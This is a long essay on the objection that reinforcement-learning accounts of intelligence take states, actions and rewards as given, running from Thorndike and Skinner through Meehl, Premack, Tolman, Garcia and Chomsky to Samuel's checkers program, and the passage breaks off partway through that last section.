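# Who defines the states, actions and rewards: an objection to behaviourist models of learning

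## What a reinforcement model takes as given

Reinforcement learning is learning from experience which actions bring the most reward over time. It is also the name of the field that studies this problem. The learner may be an animal, a person or a computer program. If a reward follows an action, the learner becomes more likely to repeat that action in the same situation. Psychologists developed the idea through experiments on cats, rats and pigeons. Computer scientists later gave it a mathematical form, and engineers now use it to train programs that play Go, steer drones and answer questions.

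An old objection to explaining intelligence this way is that, before any learning starts, someone or something must settle what counts as a situation, an action and a reward. These choices make up the problem formulation, and whoever makes them is the designer, such as an experimenter, a programmer or a company. The learning rule then works on a ready-made list of states, list of actions and stream of numbers. According to the objection, most of the intelligence lies in the formulation but is credited to the reward rule. Noam Chomsky raised a version of this objection against the psychologist B. F. Skinner in 1959. Richard Loosemore, in *Is Global Reinforcement Learning (RL) a Fantasy?*, and Herbert Roitblat have since applied it to reinforcement learning as a theory of intelligence.

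### From the law of effect to a formal problem

In the 1890s the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes, with food in view outside, and timed how long they took to get out. One door opened only after the cat had pressed a platform, clawed at a string and pushed a bar. The times fell over repeated trials, for example from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. From such results Thorndike drew the law of effect, which he stated in 1911. Under this law, when an animal responds to the same situation in several ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, and so more likely when it recurs, while those closely followed by discomfort become less likely.

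The law assumes that the situation, the response and the satisfaction have already been identified. This caused little trouble in Thorndike's boxes, because he had built the situation himself and the cats already had the responses. A confined cat scratches, claws and bites by instinct, and the movement that opened the door came from those instinctive movements, not from every movement a cat's muscles could make.

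Behaviourism, which became the dominant style of research in psychology in the 1930s, turned this into a general programme of explaining behaviour by stimuli, responses and reinforcement, without inner representations. Collins (2024), in the encyclopedia article *Reinforcement Learning*, recounts that behaviourists thought trial and error could train any behaviour. In a recent favourable account, *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, the journalist Crair (2025) calls the reinforcement learning behind today's most advanced AI systems "far more pigeon than human". But a pigeon hatches with its eyes and its ability to peck, whereas somebody has to define what a program can observe and do.

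The standard formal statement of the problem, the Markov decision process, shows most clearly what a program needs. It goes back to the mathematician Richard Bellman in 1957. Gureckis writes it as five items, ⟨S, A, T, R, γ⟩, in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*. S is the set of states, which are the descriptions of the situation that the learner bases its choices on (in chess, the position of the pieces). A is the set of actions. The transition function T gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. The reward function R assigns a single number to each step. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much a later reward counts relative to an immediate one. The learner must find a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each state, that maximizes the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards in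 order.

"Markov" means that the present state and action fix the probabilities of what comes next, so that also knowing the earlier history would not change them. This is a requirement on whoever defines the states, not a claim about the world. Gureckis therefore separates the state from the observation, which is what the learner's sensors deliver at one moment and may be less than the state it needs.

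Q-learning, which Chris Watkins published in 1989, is a simple rule for solving such a problem when the learner does not know T or R in advance. The learner keeps a table with one entry, Q(s, a), for every pair of a state s and an action a. The entry is an estimate of the total discounted reward that will follow if the learner takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. After every step the learner corrects the entry it has just used:

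Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and max Q(s′, a′) is the largest entry for s′ over all the actions a′ available there. The bracketed expression is a prediction error, the new estimate of the step's value minus the old one. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of the error the learner corrects at once. The learner usually takes the action with the largest entry, but occasionally takes another at random, since it cannot learn about an action it never tries.

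If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable pace, the rule provably makes the table converge with probability 1 to the correct values. The largest entry for each state then gives a policy that is optimal for the states, actions and rewards that the designer wrote down. *Artificial Intelligence* begins its description of a reinforcement learner by stating that it is "given the possible states and the set of actions it can carry out".

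### A rat at a junction

A rat starts at the foot of a T-shaped maze, where a light indicates left or right, each half of the time. The rat walks to the junction, where it can no longer see the light, and turns into one of the arms. It receives a reward of 1 if the arm matches the light and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the state is only the rat's location. The table then has two entries for the junction, one for going left and one for going right. A left turn gives a reward of 1 on half of the trials and 0 on the other half, so its entry moves towards 0.5 and fluctuates around it. (The trial ends in the arm, so the term for the next state is zero. With α = 0.1, a rewarded left turn moves the entry from 0.5 to 0.55 and an unrewarded one moves it to 0.45.) The entry for going right does the same. If the rat goes left with probability p, its average reward is ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, whatever p is.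 More trials or a better learning rule would not help, because every policy that depends on location alone has the same average reward.

If the state also includes the remembered light, the junction splits into two states, one after a left light and one after a right light, each with its own pair of entries. After a left light, going left always gives a reward of 1, so with the same α its entry rises from 0 to 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and on towards 1, while the entry for going right stays at 0. The entry for walking up from the foot of the maze also rises. Walking gives no reward, but it leads to a state whose best entry approaches 1, so with γ = 0.9 its own entry approaches 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. With the learning rule unchanged, the rat now gets a reward of 1 on every trial, except when it tries an action at random.

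Neuroscientists meet the same difficulty in their models. *Latent representations in hippocampal network model co-evolve with behavioral exploration* (2024) describes an agent that crosses a grid to a reward port. It gets a reward there only if it has passed a certain cue on the way, and otherwise gets a punishment. Plain Q-learning fails to solve this task when the states are locations. But how much a poor choice of state hurts learning depends on the task. *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* (2020) sets out two descriptions of a problem in which an animal moves between two sites whose value changes over time. If the state is only the current site, a fast learner may still follow the changes, though clearly less well than a learner whose state is the inferred probability that the site is giving rewards. Learning fast doesn't help the rat in the T, because the light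 is drawn afresh on every trial and there is no trend to follow.

Gureckis points out that a state can be defined to include the contents of the learner's memory, and with the right contents the Markov condition holds again. This solution is general in principle, but it is hard to know what to remember. A designer who doesn't know that the light matters might store everything. But twenty irrelevant yes-or-no details (was the door shut, was the radio on) split each of the two junction states into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 versions, and a learner that uses a table has to learn each one from scratch. If the designer stores the whole history, no state ever recurs. Generalising across similar states reduces this problem, but something has to determine which states are similar.

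The actions have also been defined conveniently, since the rat could "go left", and no muscle has a command for that. If going left instead required one exact sequence of ten muscle commands, with four options for each, there would be 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. A rat trying one at random every second would take about twelve days of non-stop trying, on average, to get its first reward. Until then, r and every entry in the table are 0, so the prediction error is also 0 and the rule changes nothing. A real rat would have an easier time, since plenty of inexact sequences would get it round the corner. A trainer could also reward movements that are nearly right, but would have to know which ones those are.

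Finally, the designer could keep the good states and the convenient actions but give the rat a reward of 1 for entering the left arm, whatever the light was. With the same learning rule, the rat now learns to go left every time, which is perfect behaviour under the new reward but earns 0.5 under the old one. It no longer needs to remember the light, so the designer cannot choose the states well without knowing the reward. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) discusses this dependence and criticises computational accounts of purposeful behaviour for mostly leaving out how goals shape a learner's representation of its world.

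### Where the agent ends

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, calls the learner and decision-maker the agent, and everything outside it the environment. The environment includes anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily, so a robot's motors and sensors belong to it, as do an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. On this account, a whole animal or robot consists of many agents along with other components.

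Reward falls outside the agent by the same rule. The computation that produces the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. A chess program that could set its own score could raise it without learning any chess. The boundary depends on what the agent can control, not what it knows, so an agent may know exactly how its reward is computed and still find it hard to obtain. In an animal, whatever parts of the brain generate pleasure and pain therefore count as "environment", even though they are inside the skull.

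This convention is sensible for the mathematics, but it hides a great deal of machinery. One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge, but the designers exclude recharging when the battery is high because it would always be foolish. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. With two options in one state and three in the other, there are six fixed policies, and the rewards are used to select one of them. The robot's more impressive abilities, such as recognising cans, finding its way around the office and working its gripper, come from other components, which the model counts as part of the environment.

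Sutton and Barto acknowledge this openly. They assume that some preprocessing system, nominally part of the environment, produces the state signal. They call the choice of representations more art than science at present, and set it aside to concentrate on decisions. In an exercise, they ask whether a driver's actions are movements of the pedals and wheel, the torque on the tyres, muscle twitches or the choice of where to drive, and whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one answer.

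*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) points out that the same preprocessing step can be treated as part of the agent or part of the environment, and that the optimal values depend on which is chosen. Suppose a filter discards the light before the rat chooses a turn. If the filter belongs to the environment, the best possible score is 0.5, and a rat that scores 0.5 is behaving optimally. If the filter belongs to the agent, the best possible score is 1, and the same rat making the same turns gets half of what it could. Where the designer draws the boundary therefore determines whether the failure is the learner's or the designer's.

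Perhaps the learner could itself move the line between actions and observations. In *The Agent-Environment Boundary* (2024), Gupta suggests that this line can shift as an agent's control and understanding of its environment grow. The designer would then have one less decision to make, but Gupta illustrates the idea only with simple examples.

### How much the objection claims

People who raise the objection do not all mean the same thing by it, and an answer to one version can leave another standing.

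The mildest version of the objection is that the model is incomplete. The learning rule may be entirely right, but a second theory is still needed to explain where states, actions and rewards come from. Collins largely agrees. She calls "What are the states and actions?" a fundamental question that researchers often overlook, because cognitive scientists typically take the answer for granted and AI researchers fix it in advance, with notable exceptions in both fields. Sutton and Barto would largely accept the point too, since they deny that reinforcement learning implies a blank slate and compare the knowledge that engineers build in with what evolution provides to animals. An incomplete theory is not necessarily a bad one. A theory of planetary motion, for example, takes the masses and starting positions of the planets as given. Incompleteness becomes a serious problem when the missing part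 is most of what one wanted to understand, and the next step is then to look for a mechanism that finds good states and actions from experience.

Calling the model circular is a stronger claim, because it means that the model explains nothing until one already has the answer. In psychology, the worry is that if a reinforcer is defined as an event that makes the response before it more likely, then "reinforcers make responses more likely" cannot be false. The same mistake can be made with states. Someone sees one rat score 1 and concludes that its state includes the light, then sees another score 0.5 and concludes that its state does not. The model fits both rats, but it would have fitted any other result too. To avoid this, one has to identify the states and reinforcers independently, before looking at the behaviour they are supposed to explain.

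A program avoids the problem of definitions, because its reward is a number that anyone can look up in the code, but it raises a worry about the designer. If choosing the state well requires knowing that the light predicts the arm, then the designer has already supplied the intelligence that the model was meant to explain. The explanation is circular only if the designer's job needs intelligence. If evolution or a blind search can do that job well enough, the explanation works, though it is then partly an explanation by evolution or by search.

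The boldest version of the objection is that reward contributes so little that a theory of intelligence can leave it out. The rat example allows a rough count. With the light in the state, and "left" and "right" as the actions, there are four fixed policies: follow the light, do the opposite, always go left, and always go right. Reward singles out one of the four, which takes two bits of information, or two yes-or-no answers. Singling out one muscle sequence among 1,048,576 takes twenty bits. By putting "left" and "right" on the list of actions, the designer supplied twenty bits for each action, or forty in all, before the first trial. Choosing the light as the thing to remember added more. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that only one exact sequence works for each action, but this is the kind of imbalance on which the objection rests.

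Even so, this does not show that the theory can do without reward. Without reward, a rat that remembers the light perfectly and turns flawlessly in both directions still cannot tell whether to follow the light or do the opposite. If it chooses at random, it earns 0.5 on average, the same as the rat with no memory. Something has to supply the last two bits. It could be an instruction, an example to copy or an inborn preference, but anyone who wants to drop reward from the theory has to show that one of these generally supplies them instead.

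## The dispute over stimulus, response and reinforcement in psychology, 1930 to 1970

In the early 1930s B. F. Skinner, a young researcher at Harvard, was training rats to press a lever for food and had to decide what counted as a press. A rat can push a lever with either paw or its nose, hard or softly, and no two pushes are exactly alike. In his 1935 paper *The Generic Nature of the Concepts of Stimulus and Response*, he argued that a stimulus and a response are each a class of events, and that only experiments can settle which events belong to each class. In a later comment on the paper, included in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Recent Issues. Chapter 12* (2019), he said that a reflex, by which he meant a stimulus paired with a response, was not something anyone could observe on a given occasion.

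### How Skinner picked out his classes

Skinner defined a response as the class of movements that gave the most orderly results. To find it, he started with a rough class, narrowed or widened it one property at a time, and watched whether the results became more orderly, meaning that they formed a smooth curve that came out the same when he repeated the experiment. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for food, and the food then stops. In successive five-minute periods the rat presses 40, 32, 26, 21 and 17 times, a drop of about a fifth each time. If the experimenter counts only presses with the left paw, the numbers might be 31, 9, 22, 4 and 15, because the rat keeps switching paws. Narrowing the class has made the results less orderly, so the paw is not part of what defines the response. Widening the class to include every movement near the lever would also make the curve less smooth,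 since sniffing and scratching have little to do with the food.

The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 34* reproduces Skinner's rule that no property may define a class "until its experimental reality has been demonstrated". The rule excluded many everyday words for behaviour. One observer may think that a rat crouching in a corner is hiding, and another that it is resting. An extract from the same paper, also from the Foundation, attributes the problem to such "private defining properties", which change when somebody else repeats the experiment.

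The charge that behaviourists simply took their categories for granted is unfair to Skinner, who saw the problem 24 years before Chomsky's review and proposed a test. But the test can only be applied to a class that somebody has already thought of and built a device to record. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's (2016) edition of his book *The Behavior of Organisms* describes an early apparatus in which a hungry rat pushed aside the cover of a food tray, and each movement of the cover raised a pen by one unit. A push with the nose and a push with the paw left the same mark. The pen's record could have shown that cover-pushing was a disorderly class, but not what a better class would be. Critics also point to the box, a bare space with a lever, a tray and perhaps a light, from which Skinner had removed most of what a rat might otherwise have responded to.

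The rule for rewarding the rat can also create the class of action. If the lever releases food only after long presses, the rat comes to make long presses, and "long press" becomes an orderly class although it was not one before. This weakens the objection somewhat, because the reward has helped to form the action. Still, the experimenter chose the criterion of length and needed a rat that sometimes pressed long enough to get its first pellet.

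### Whether the law of effect is circular

Skinner's test dealt with stimulus and response, but the more prominent dispute of the 1940s was over reward. Thorndike had tried to define a satisfying state of affairs without mentioning feelings. He defined it as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about or keep. Postman (1947), in *The History and Present Status of the Law of Effect*, thought this definition risked being circular. He wrote that a critic could reword it as "The animal does what it does because it does it", though he granted that this was probably not entirely fair. His serious complaint was that Thorndike and his associates had made no significant attempt to establish what was satisfying outside the learning experiment, so they could not also call satisfaction the cause of the learning.

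Three years later, Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gave the most careful answer. In *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, Meehl (1950) distinguished circular definitions, which use the word they define, from circular proofs, which assume their conclusion. He found neither in the law of effect. One can define a reinforcer as a stimulus that increases the strength of the responses just before it, and then measure strength without any idea of reward. Nor was anyone proving the law by assuming it, since psychologists on both sides were running experiments to test it.

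Meehl admitted that he was still uneasy. Something always changes after a response, if only the sensations from the animal's own muscles. Whenever a response grew stronger, a psychologist could therefore call one of these changes the reinforcer, and the law would never fail.

To remove the discomfort, Meehl imagined a Martian, who has never felt a need or a satisfaction, watching a rat in a T-maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, but after some trials it nearly always turns right. The Martian lists what happens only after a right turn. The rat ends up nearer a green wall, has twisted its body to the right, sits in a box with knots in the wood, is closer to the North Pole and to a dynamo across the campus, and finds a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian then changes these conditions one at a time, using new rats. Only the seeds affect which way the rats turn, and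 their effect is much stronger if the rats have not eaten for 23 hours.

So far he has a law about one reinforcer, one response and one setting. Next he tries the seeds on other things that a rat can learn, such as pulling a chain or rolling a marble, and they work there too. Meehl calls such a reinforcer trans-situational. After trying water, mates and other reinforcers in the same way, the Martian arrives at two general claims:

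- The Weak Law of Effect: every reinforcer is trans-situational. If a stimulus strengthens one learnable response, it will strengthen the others.
- The Strong Law of Effect: every strengthening of a response through learning requires a trans-situational reinforcer.

Experiments could show either claim to be false. The Weak Law would be in doubt if a stimulus strengthened right turns but could not strengthen chain-pulling in a species known to be able to learn it. Learning with no such reinforcer present would count against the Strong Law. Once the Martian has tested the seeds in the maze, he can use them to explain why a rat in another laboratory presses a lever, much as a spring explains why a door keeps closing. People don't find the spring explanation circular, even though someone had to learn by experiment what springs do.

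This answers the charge as Postman put it, but Meehl reaches his result by treating the definitions of stimulus and response as settled. He supplies his Martian with the description of a rat that "turns right" and a list of six consequences. He admits that defining his basic terms, "response" above all, presents "terrible difficulties", and sets these aside. The exceptions he allows also concern the stimulus or the response. A reinforcer may fail if the animal cannot tell the stimuli apart, if the response is too complex for the species, or if another response interferes, as when a very hungry cat has to carry a piece of fresh liver across the room and put it in a box before it gets any food. Meehl requires independent evidence for each exception, but he also remarks that an experimenter whose food fails to strengthen a response will hardly ever ask what is wrong with the food, and will look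 for the fault in the setting or the response. By 1950, then, psychologists had more confidence in reward than in the other parts of the scheme, and they blamed failures on their choice of stimulus and response.

### Premack's ranking of activities

David Premack, at the University of Missouri, found a way to predict, before any learning took place, which activities would reinforce which others. His *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959) presented his account of reinforcement as a generalization rather than a theory. He proposed treating the reinforcer as an activity, such as eating, rather than a thing, such as food, and measuring how much an animal does each activity when both are freely available. Simply Psychology's *The Premack Principle in Psychology* gives the resulting rule that activity A will reinforce activity B if and only if the animal, left to itself, does A at a higher rate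 than B. Premack first tried this with young children, using a pinball machine and a candy dispenser. Children who preferred the machine ate more candy when they had to eat in order to play, and children who preferred candy played more when they had to play in order to eat.

His experiments with rats went further and reversed the relation within the same animals. According to Tufts University's *The economics of reinforcement*, a rat with plenty of water spends more time running in a wheel than drinking, but it drinks more if the wheel is locked until it drinks. After a period without water, the rat prefers drinking to running, and it runs more if it has to run to get water. Eisenberger and colleagues (1967) report that in both arrangements the more probable activity reinforced the less probable one. In a follow-up whose abstract appears in Behaviorist Book Club's *ABA Fundamentals*, rats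 had to lick the water tube between 10 and 300 times to free the wheel for 2 to 20 seconds. Within that range, the rats licked more when more licks were required, and they also changed the length of their bursts of licking.

Premack's rule avoids circularity because the experimenter measures the two preferences before making the prediction. It also contradicts Meehl's Weak Law. If an animal's activities form a ranking, one in the middle will reinforce those below it but not those above it, however learnable they are. Premack found this pattern in a Cebus monkey, where handling one device reinforced handling less probable devices but not more probable ones. Meehl had said that exceptions would do little harm if they could be identified, and they can be identified from Premack's ranking. But "water is a reinforcer" is then no longer a fact about water, because whether it is true depends on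 what else the animal could be doing and how much of it the animal has done lately.

Later work changed the rule again. In 1974 William Timberlake and James Allison argued that what matters is whether the arrangement keeps the animal below its usual amount of the rewarding activity. Write I for the amount of the required activity that the experimenter demands, C for the amount of the rewarding activity that this earns, and O_I and O_C for the amounts of each that the animal chooses when both are free. The rewarding activity should reinforce the other whenever

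I / C > O_I / O_C

Suppose that a rat left alone for an hour runs for 20 minutes and drinks for 5. By Premack's rule, drinking cannot reinforce running. Now suppose the rat must run for ten minutes to earn each minute of drinking. The required ratio of running to drinking is 10/1 = 10, while the ratio when the rat was left alone was 20/5 = 4. If the rat runs only its usual 20 minutes, it gets two minutes of drinking, three fewer than it would choose, so Timberlake and Allison predict that it will run more. Experiments on rats have supported predictions that a less preferred activity can serve as a reward in this way.

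This is a real advance on one of the three terms in the objection, the reward. The animal's free choices now mostly determine what counts as a reward, so the experimenter no longer has to decide. But the experimenter still chooses the activities and the unit for comparing them. A rat might lick a tube 600 times in ten minutes, taking 100 seconds, and turn a wheel 60 times, taking 300 seconds. It prefers drinking by number of responses and running by time, so the 1959 rule gives opposite predictions depending on the unit. Premack himself later chose time as the common measure, which is sensible.

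### Learning a maze without reward

All of these accounts leave open whether an animal needs a reward to learn at all. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, at Berkeley, published the best-known experiment on this in 1930. They ran hungry rats through a maze with fourteen choice points once a day and counted how often each rat entered a blind alley. One group found food at the end every day, a second never did, and a third found food only from day 11 onwards.

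The rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never did improved only a little. Until day 11, when they first found food, the rats in the third group performed like those that never did. On day 12, after that one reward, they did as well as the rats that had found food every day (Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* charts the results), or slightly better, according to Ormrod (2008). Tolman called what had happened in the first ten days latent learning, meaning learning that does not show in behaviour until there is a reason to use it. He thought the rats had formed a "cognitive map" of the maze.

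The most important comparison is with the first group on its second day, when those rats had also had exactly one reward but their errors had not dropped sharply. The third group must therefore have learned something during the ten unrewarded days.

A rat that learned by plain Q-learning could not have done this, because every entry in its table would still have been 0 after ten days without reward. On day 11 the food raises only the entry for the last turn before the goal. The next run raises the entry for the turn before that, and so on, so the entry for the first choice point does not rise until the fourteenth rewarded run. (Versions of the rule that pass credit back along the whole run are quicker, but they too learn nothing from the unrewarded days.) The real rats apparently learned which alley leads where. In a Markov decision process this is the transition function T, and a learner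 that knows T can work out a route as soon as it finds out where the food is.

In defence of reinforcement, Meehl pointed out that the drop in errors does follow a reward, so the Strong Law, which specifies neither amounts nor times, survives. He suggested that a follower of Clark Hull, the leading theorist of drive reduction, might add that being in the maze is weakly reinforcing, and that learning with a weak reinforcer makes the animal learn faster once a strong one arrives. Others proposed that rats have a drive to explore, which exploring the maze reduces. Chomsky later objected that a drive explains nothing if the only evidence for it is the learning it is supposed to explain. This is a fair warning, but experiments that Chomsky himself cites show, independently of Tolman's maze, that exploring can act as a reinforcer. Rats learned to choose the arm that led to a complicated maze, with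 nothing else to gain, and monkeys kept solving problems to get 30 seconds at a window.

Even if some inner reward keeps the rat exploring, that reward doesn't explain how the rat learns a map. To learn which place follows which, the rat must already divide the maze into places it can recognise on the next visit. The experimenters did not give it those places, and food could not have, because there was none yet. Latent learning is therefore evidence that animals form at least some of their states themselves, before the reward that makes them useful. We can infer little from it about how they do this. A rat that had stored a chain of turns, or the smell of each corner, might have produced the same curve as one with a map, since the curve counts entries into alleys that Tolman and Honzik had classed as blind.

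### Taste, light and noise

In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling used rats' later behaviour to find out which part of a signal the rats had connected with a punishment. The rats drank water with a distinct taste, and each lick of the tube set off a flash of light and a click. The experimenters counted the taste as one cue and the light and noise together as the other. One group of rats got X-rays, which make a rat ill some time later. A second drank lithium chloride, a poison that tastes salty. A third got an electric shock at once, and a fourth got one after a delay. On other days the rats drank plain water with no light, noise or punishment. Garcia and Koelling then tested the cues separately, offering either the flavoured water without the light and noise or plain water with them.

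The rats that had been ill avoided the taste and went on drinking the "bright, noisy" water. The rats that had been shocked did the reverse. Garcia (1981) recalls that several journals rejected the paper and that one of their advisers complained that nobody knew how X-rays worked as a reinforcer. When Garcia's group repeated the experiment with food pellets, using size and taste as the cues, shock made the rats avoid the size and illness made them avoid the taste.

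The design rules out two simple explanations. Suppose that a punishment takes one unit of value from the whole signal and that the rat divides the loss between the two cues. If it divides the loss equally, each cue loses half a unit and the rat avoids both equally. If rats just notice tastes more, the taste might lose 0.9 and the light and noise 0.1. Under either explanation, the division would be the same after both punishments, but the rats divided the loss differently depending on which punishment followed.

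Some doubt remained, because illness might make a rat wary of any strong taste, and shock might make it wary of lights and noises, without the rat having learned to associate one with the other. *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*, a later review, acknowledges that the original experiment lacked important controls and describes the research that supplied them. In 1982 Gemberling and Domjan found a similar pattern in one-day-old rats, which had had almost no time to learn from experience that food can make them ill. They used floor texture instead of light and noise.

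Latent learning had suggested that the animal forms its own states. Garcia and Koelling's result suggests that much of the choice of states comes from evolution. The experimenters presented taste, light and noise together, without favouring any of them. The rats, in effect, used one description of the situation for illness and another for pain. The designer of the imaginary rat at the junction had to know the reward before choosing its states, whereas a real rat is born with part of that choice already made.

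This result counted against the belief that an animal will connect any stimulus it can perceive with any consequence. It counted less against Skinner's rule of 1935. Garcia and Koelling had varied the properties of a stimulus and found which ones entered into an orderly relation with behaviour, as the rule demands. Which properties did so depended on the reinforcer, so an experimenter cannot establish the class of stimuli once and use it for every purpose.

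### Chomsky's dilemma

In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner proposed to explain human speech with the concepts he had developed in laboratory experiments on animals. In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior* (1959), Chomsky granted that "stimulus", "response" and "reinforcement" have a fairly clear meaning when a rat presses a bar, but asked what they mean when a person talks.

He argues that a psychologist who studies behaviour outside the experimental box must choose between two definitions of stimulus and response. The broad definition counts every physical event the organism could react to as a stimulus, and every bit of its behaviour as a response. On this definition, he says, nobody has shown that behaviour is lawful, because what a person does next depends heavily on attention, intention and whim. The narrow definition, which Skinner had adopted for his rats, counts an event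 as a stimulus and a movement as a response only if experiments have found a lawful relation between them. Behaviour is then lawful by definition, but most of what people and animals do no longer counts as behaviour.

Either choice would be respectable, and Chomsky says the first admission would do a young science no harm. He objects that Skinner made neither choice consistently. Skinner cited laboratory results, which use the terms strictly, to show that his system was scientific, and then applied the terms loosely to everyday speech to show how much it covered. The book covers almost nothing if its terms are read strictly, and if they are read loosely it restates ordinary talk about meaning and wanting in a different vocabulary.

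Chomsky's example is a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". According to Skinner, subtle properties of the painting control this response. But the person could have said that the painting clashed with the wallpaper, that it was hanging crooked, or that it brought back last summer's camping trip. Skinner could only answer that some other property of the painting controlled each of these responses, and such a property can always be found. We learn what the stimulus was by hearing the response, so we cannot use the stimulus to predict the response. Inferring a rat's state from its score is circular in the same way.

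The trouble extends to the response. Chomsky accepts that in the box the experimenter can define the unit "by fiat", as a recorded press or peck, but speech has no equivalent. Skinner said that an expression like "a needle in a haystack" may work as a single unit, but he gave no way to tell when it does, or where one unit ends and the next begins. It is also unclear how to measure the strength of a unit. Skinner's signs of strength included energy, speed and repetition. By that measure, somebody who repeatedly shrieks "Beautiful!" at a painting is responding more strongly than somebody who looks at it for a long time and then murmurs the word, even though the painting's owner may well prefer the murmur.

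Chomsky thought Skinner used the term "reinforcement" even more loosely. In Skinner's book, a child who imitates an aeroplane reinforces himself, an artist is reinforced by the effect of his works on other people, and a writer is reinforced by readers who may live centuries later. The reinforcer therefore need not reach the person, or even exist, provided that the person hopes for it. "He is reinforced by it" is then another way to say "he likes it" or "he wants it".

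Skinner's looser examples fail the test in Meehl's paper because they name no reinforcer that can be tried on other responses, as the Martian's sunflower seeds could be. Meehl considered a rat that keeps turning right for no outside reward. He was willing to call right turns self-reinforcing, but only because an experimenter could in principle check. The experimenter could block the sensations that come from turning and see whether the learning stops, or produce them artificially after another movement, such as lifting a paw, and see whether the rat lifts its paw more often. Nobody can give a writer the admiration of readers not yet born, take it away, and try it after another response.

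Chomsky concluded that the speaker contributes far more than Skinner allowed. He pointed to children of immigrants who pick up a second language in the street, down to the last detail of pronunciation, with no adult carefully rewarding them for it. This argument against reward as the main way people learn language is partly independent of the dilemma, which shows only that Skinner's terms had lost their content. The dilemma does not explain what goes on inside the speaker, and Chomsky said that the missing factors could not yet be specified precisely. Terms such as "attention" and "whim" can also be chosen after the fact to fit whatever the speaker did.

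### MacCorquodale's reply

Skinner never answered Chomsky's review at length. When Chomsky reprinted it in 1967, he wrote that he knew of no attempt to answer its criticisms. Kenneth MacCorquodale, a colleague of Meehl's at Minnesota, published a reply in the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* in 1970.

MacCorquodale argued that *Verbal Behavior* is a hypothesis. It reports no new experiments on speech. Skinner proposed that principles established in laboratory work with animals are enough to explain speech, without separate laws for language. MacCorquodale therefore thought it was no objection that Skinner had not demonstrated this. He also thought that Chomsky had spent much of his effort on doctrines Skinner did not hold, notably the idea that every reinforcer works by reducing a drive. He has a point here, and Chomsky had mentioned in a parenthesis that Skinner rejected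 that idea.

MacCorquodale replied to the painting example that many variables act on a speaker at once, including the listener, the speaker's history and what somebody has just said. He argued that which property of the painting controls the remark is a question of fact. We may be unable to answer it for a visitor to a gallery, but that does not make the stimulus something inside the visitor's head.

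Claims of stimulus control can be tested, which defeats the strongest form of Chomsky's charge, that such claims are empty in principle. Suppose a researcher suspects that a certain treatment of light makes a viewer say "Dutch". She can show the viewer pairs of pictures that differ in little but the light, ask which country each picture comes from, and check whether the answers change with the light. If they do, she has identified the stimulus before the next response, using the method Skinner set out in 1935.

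But she had to ask which country the picture comes from. That question limits the viewer to a few answers, just as the bare box left the rat with little to do but press, and the suspicion about the light was her own. Once she stops asking, the viewer may talk about the wallpaper again, and her finding doesn't predict when. So the practical half of the painting example still stands. So does the problem of units, because calling the book a hypothesis doesn't settle whether "a needle in a haystack" is one response or several, and until someone settles that there is nothing definite to count. In place of readers not yet born, the hypothesis would at least need something an experimenter can identify, such as praise the writer has already received.

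The defence also weakens Skinner's case. If the extension to speech is a hypothesis, the smooth curves from the laboratory make it worth testing but are not evidence that it is true. Chomsky's complaint about borrowed rigour was largely that readers would treat the curves as evidence.

MacCorquodale is probably right to appeal to the speaker's history, since somebody who mentions a camping trip in front of a landscape has presumably been on one. But a speaker's whole history never occurs twice, so to predict a remark from it, one would have to specify beforehand which parts of the past matter for which remarks. Neither Skinner nor MacCorquodale had a method for doing that.

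## What programmers supplied to early learning programs, 1959 to 1998

A psychologist can leave open which parts of a person's past matter for the next remark, but a programmer has to settle such things before the program can run. This makes early learning programs unusually good evidence. Critics have tended to conflate two complaints about them. One is that the program learned nothing, because everything of value was there at the start. The milder complaint is that it learned something, but its admirers credited the learning rule with the programmer's work as well. For each program, we can list what the programmer wrote beforehand and what changed during training, and then ask which complaint fits.

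### Samuel's checkers features

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that played checkers and improved with practice. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) reported that it could learn to play better than its programmer in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He also reported that he had given the program the rules, "a sense of direction" and a "redundant and incomplete list of parameters".

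To choose a move, the program looked several moves ahead and gave each position it reached a score. It then worked backwards, on the assumption that the opponent would always pick the reply that was worst for the program. The score was the piece advantage plus a weighted sum of sixteen other features:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each f compares the two sides on one feature of the board, and each w is a weight. One feature counts the men on eight central squares, another counts the squares that a side can move to, and another counts the single empty squares that separate two pieces on a diagonal. Samuel had written 38 features. The program used 16 at a time and kept the other 22 in reserve.

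After each move, the program compared its earlier score for the previous position with the score it now got by looking ahead from the current one. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so the features that had counted in the program's favour deserved more weight and those that had counted against it less. The program set the weights from a running record of how well each feature's sign had matched the sign of the difference between the two scores. The feature with the worst record got a mark against it, and after eight marks the program moved it to the bottom of the reserve list and replaced it with another.

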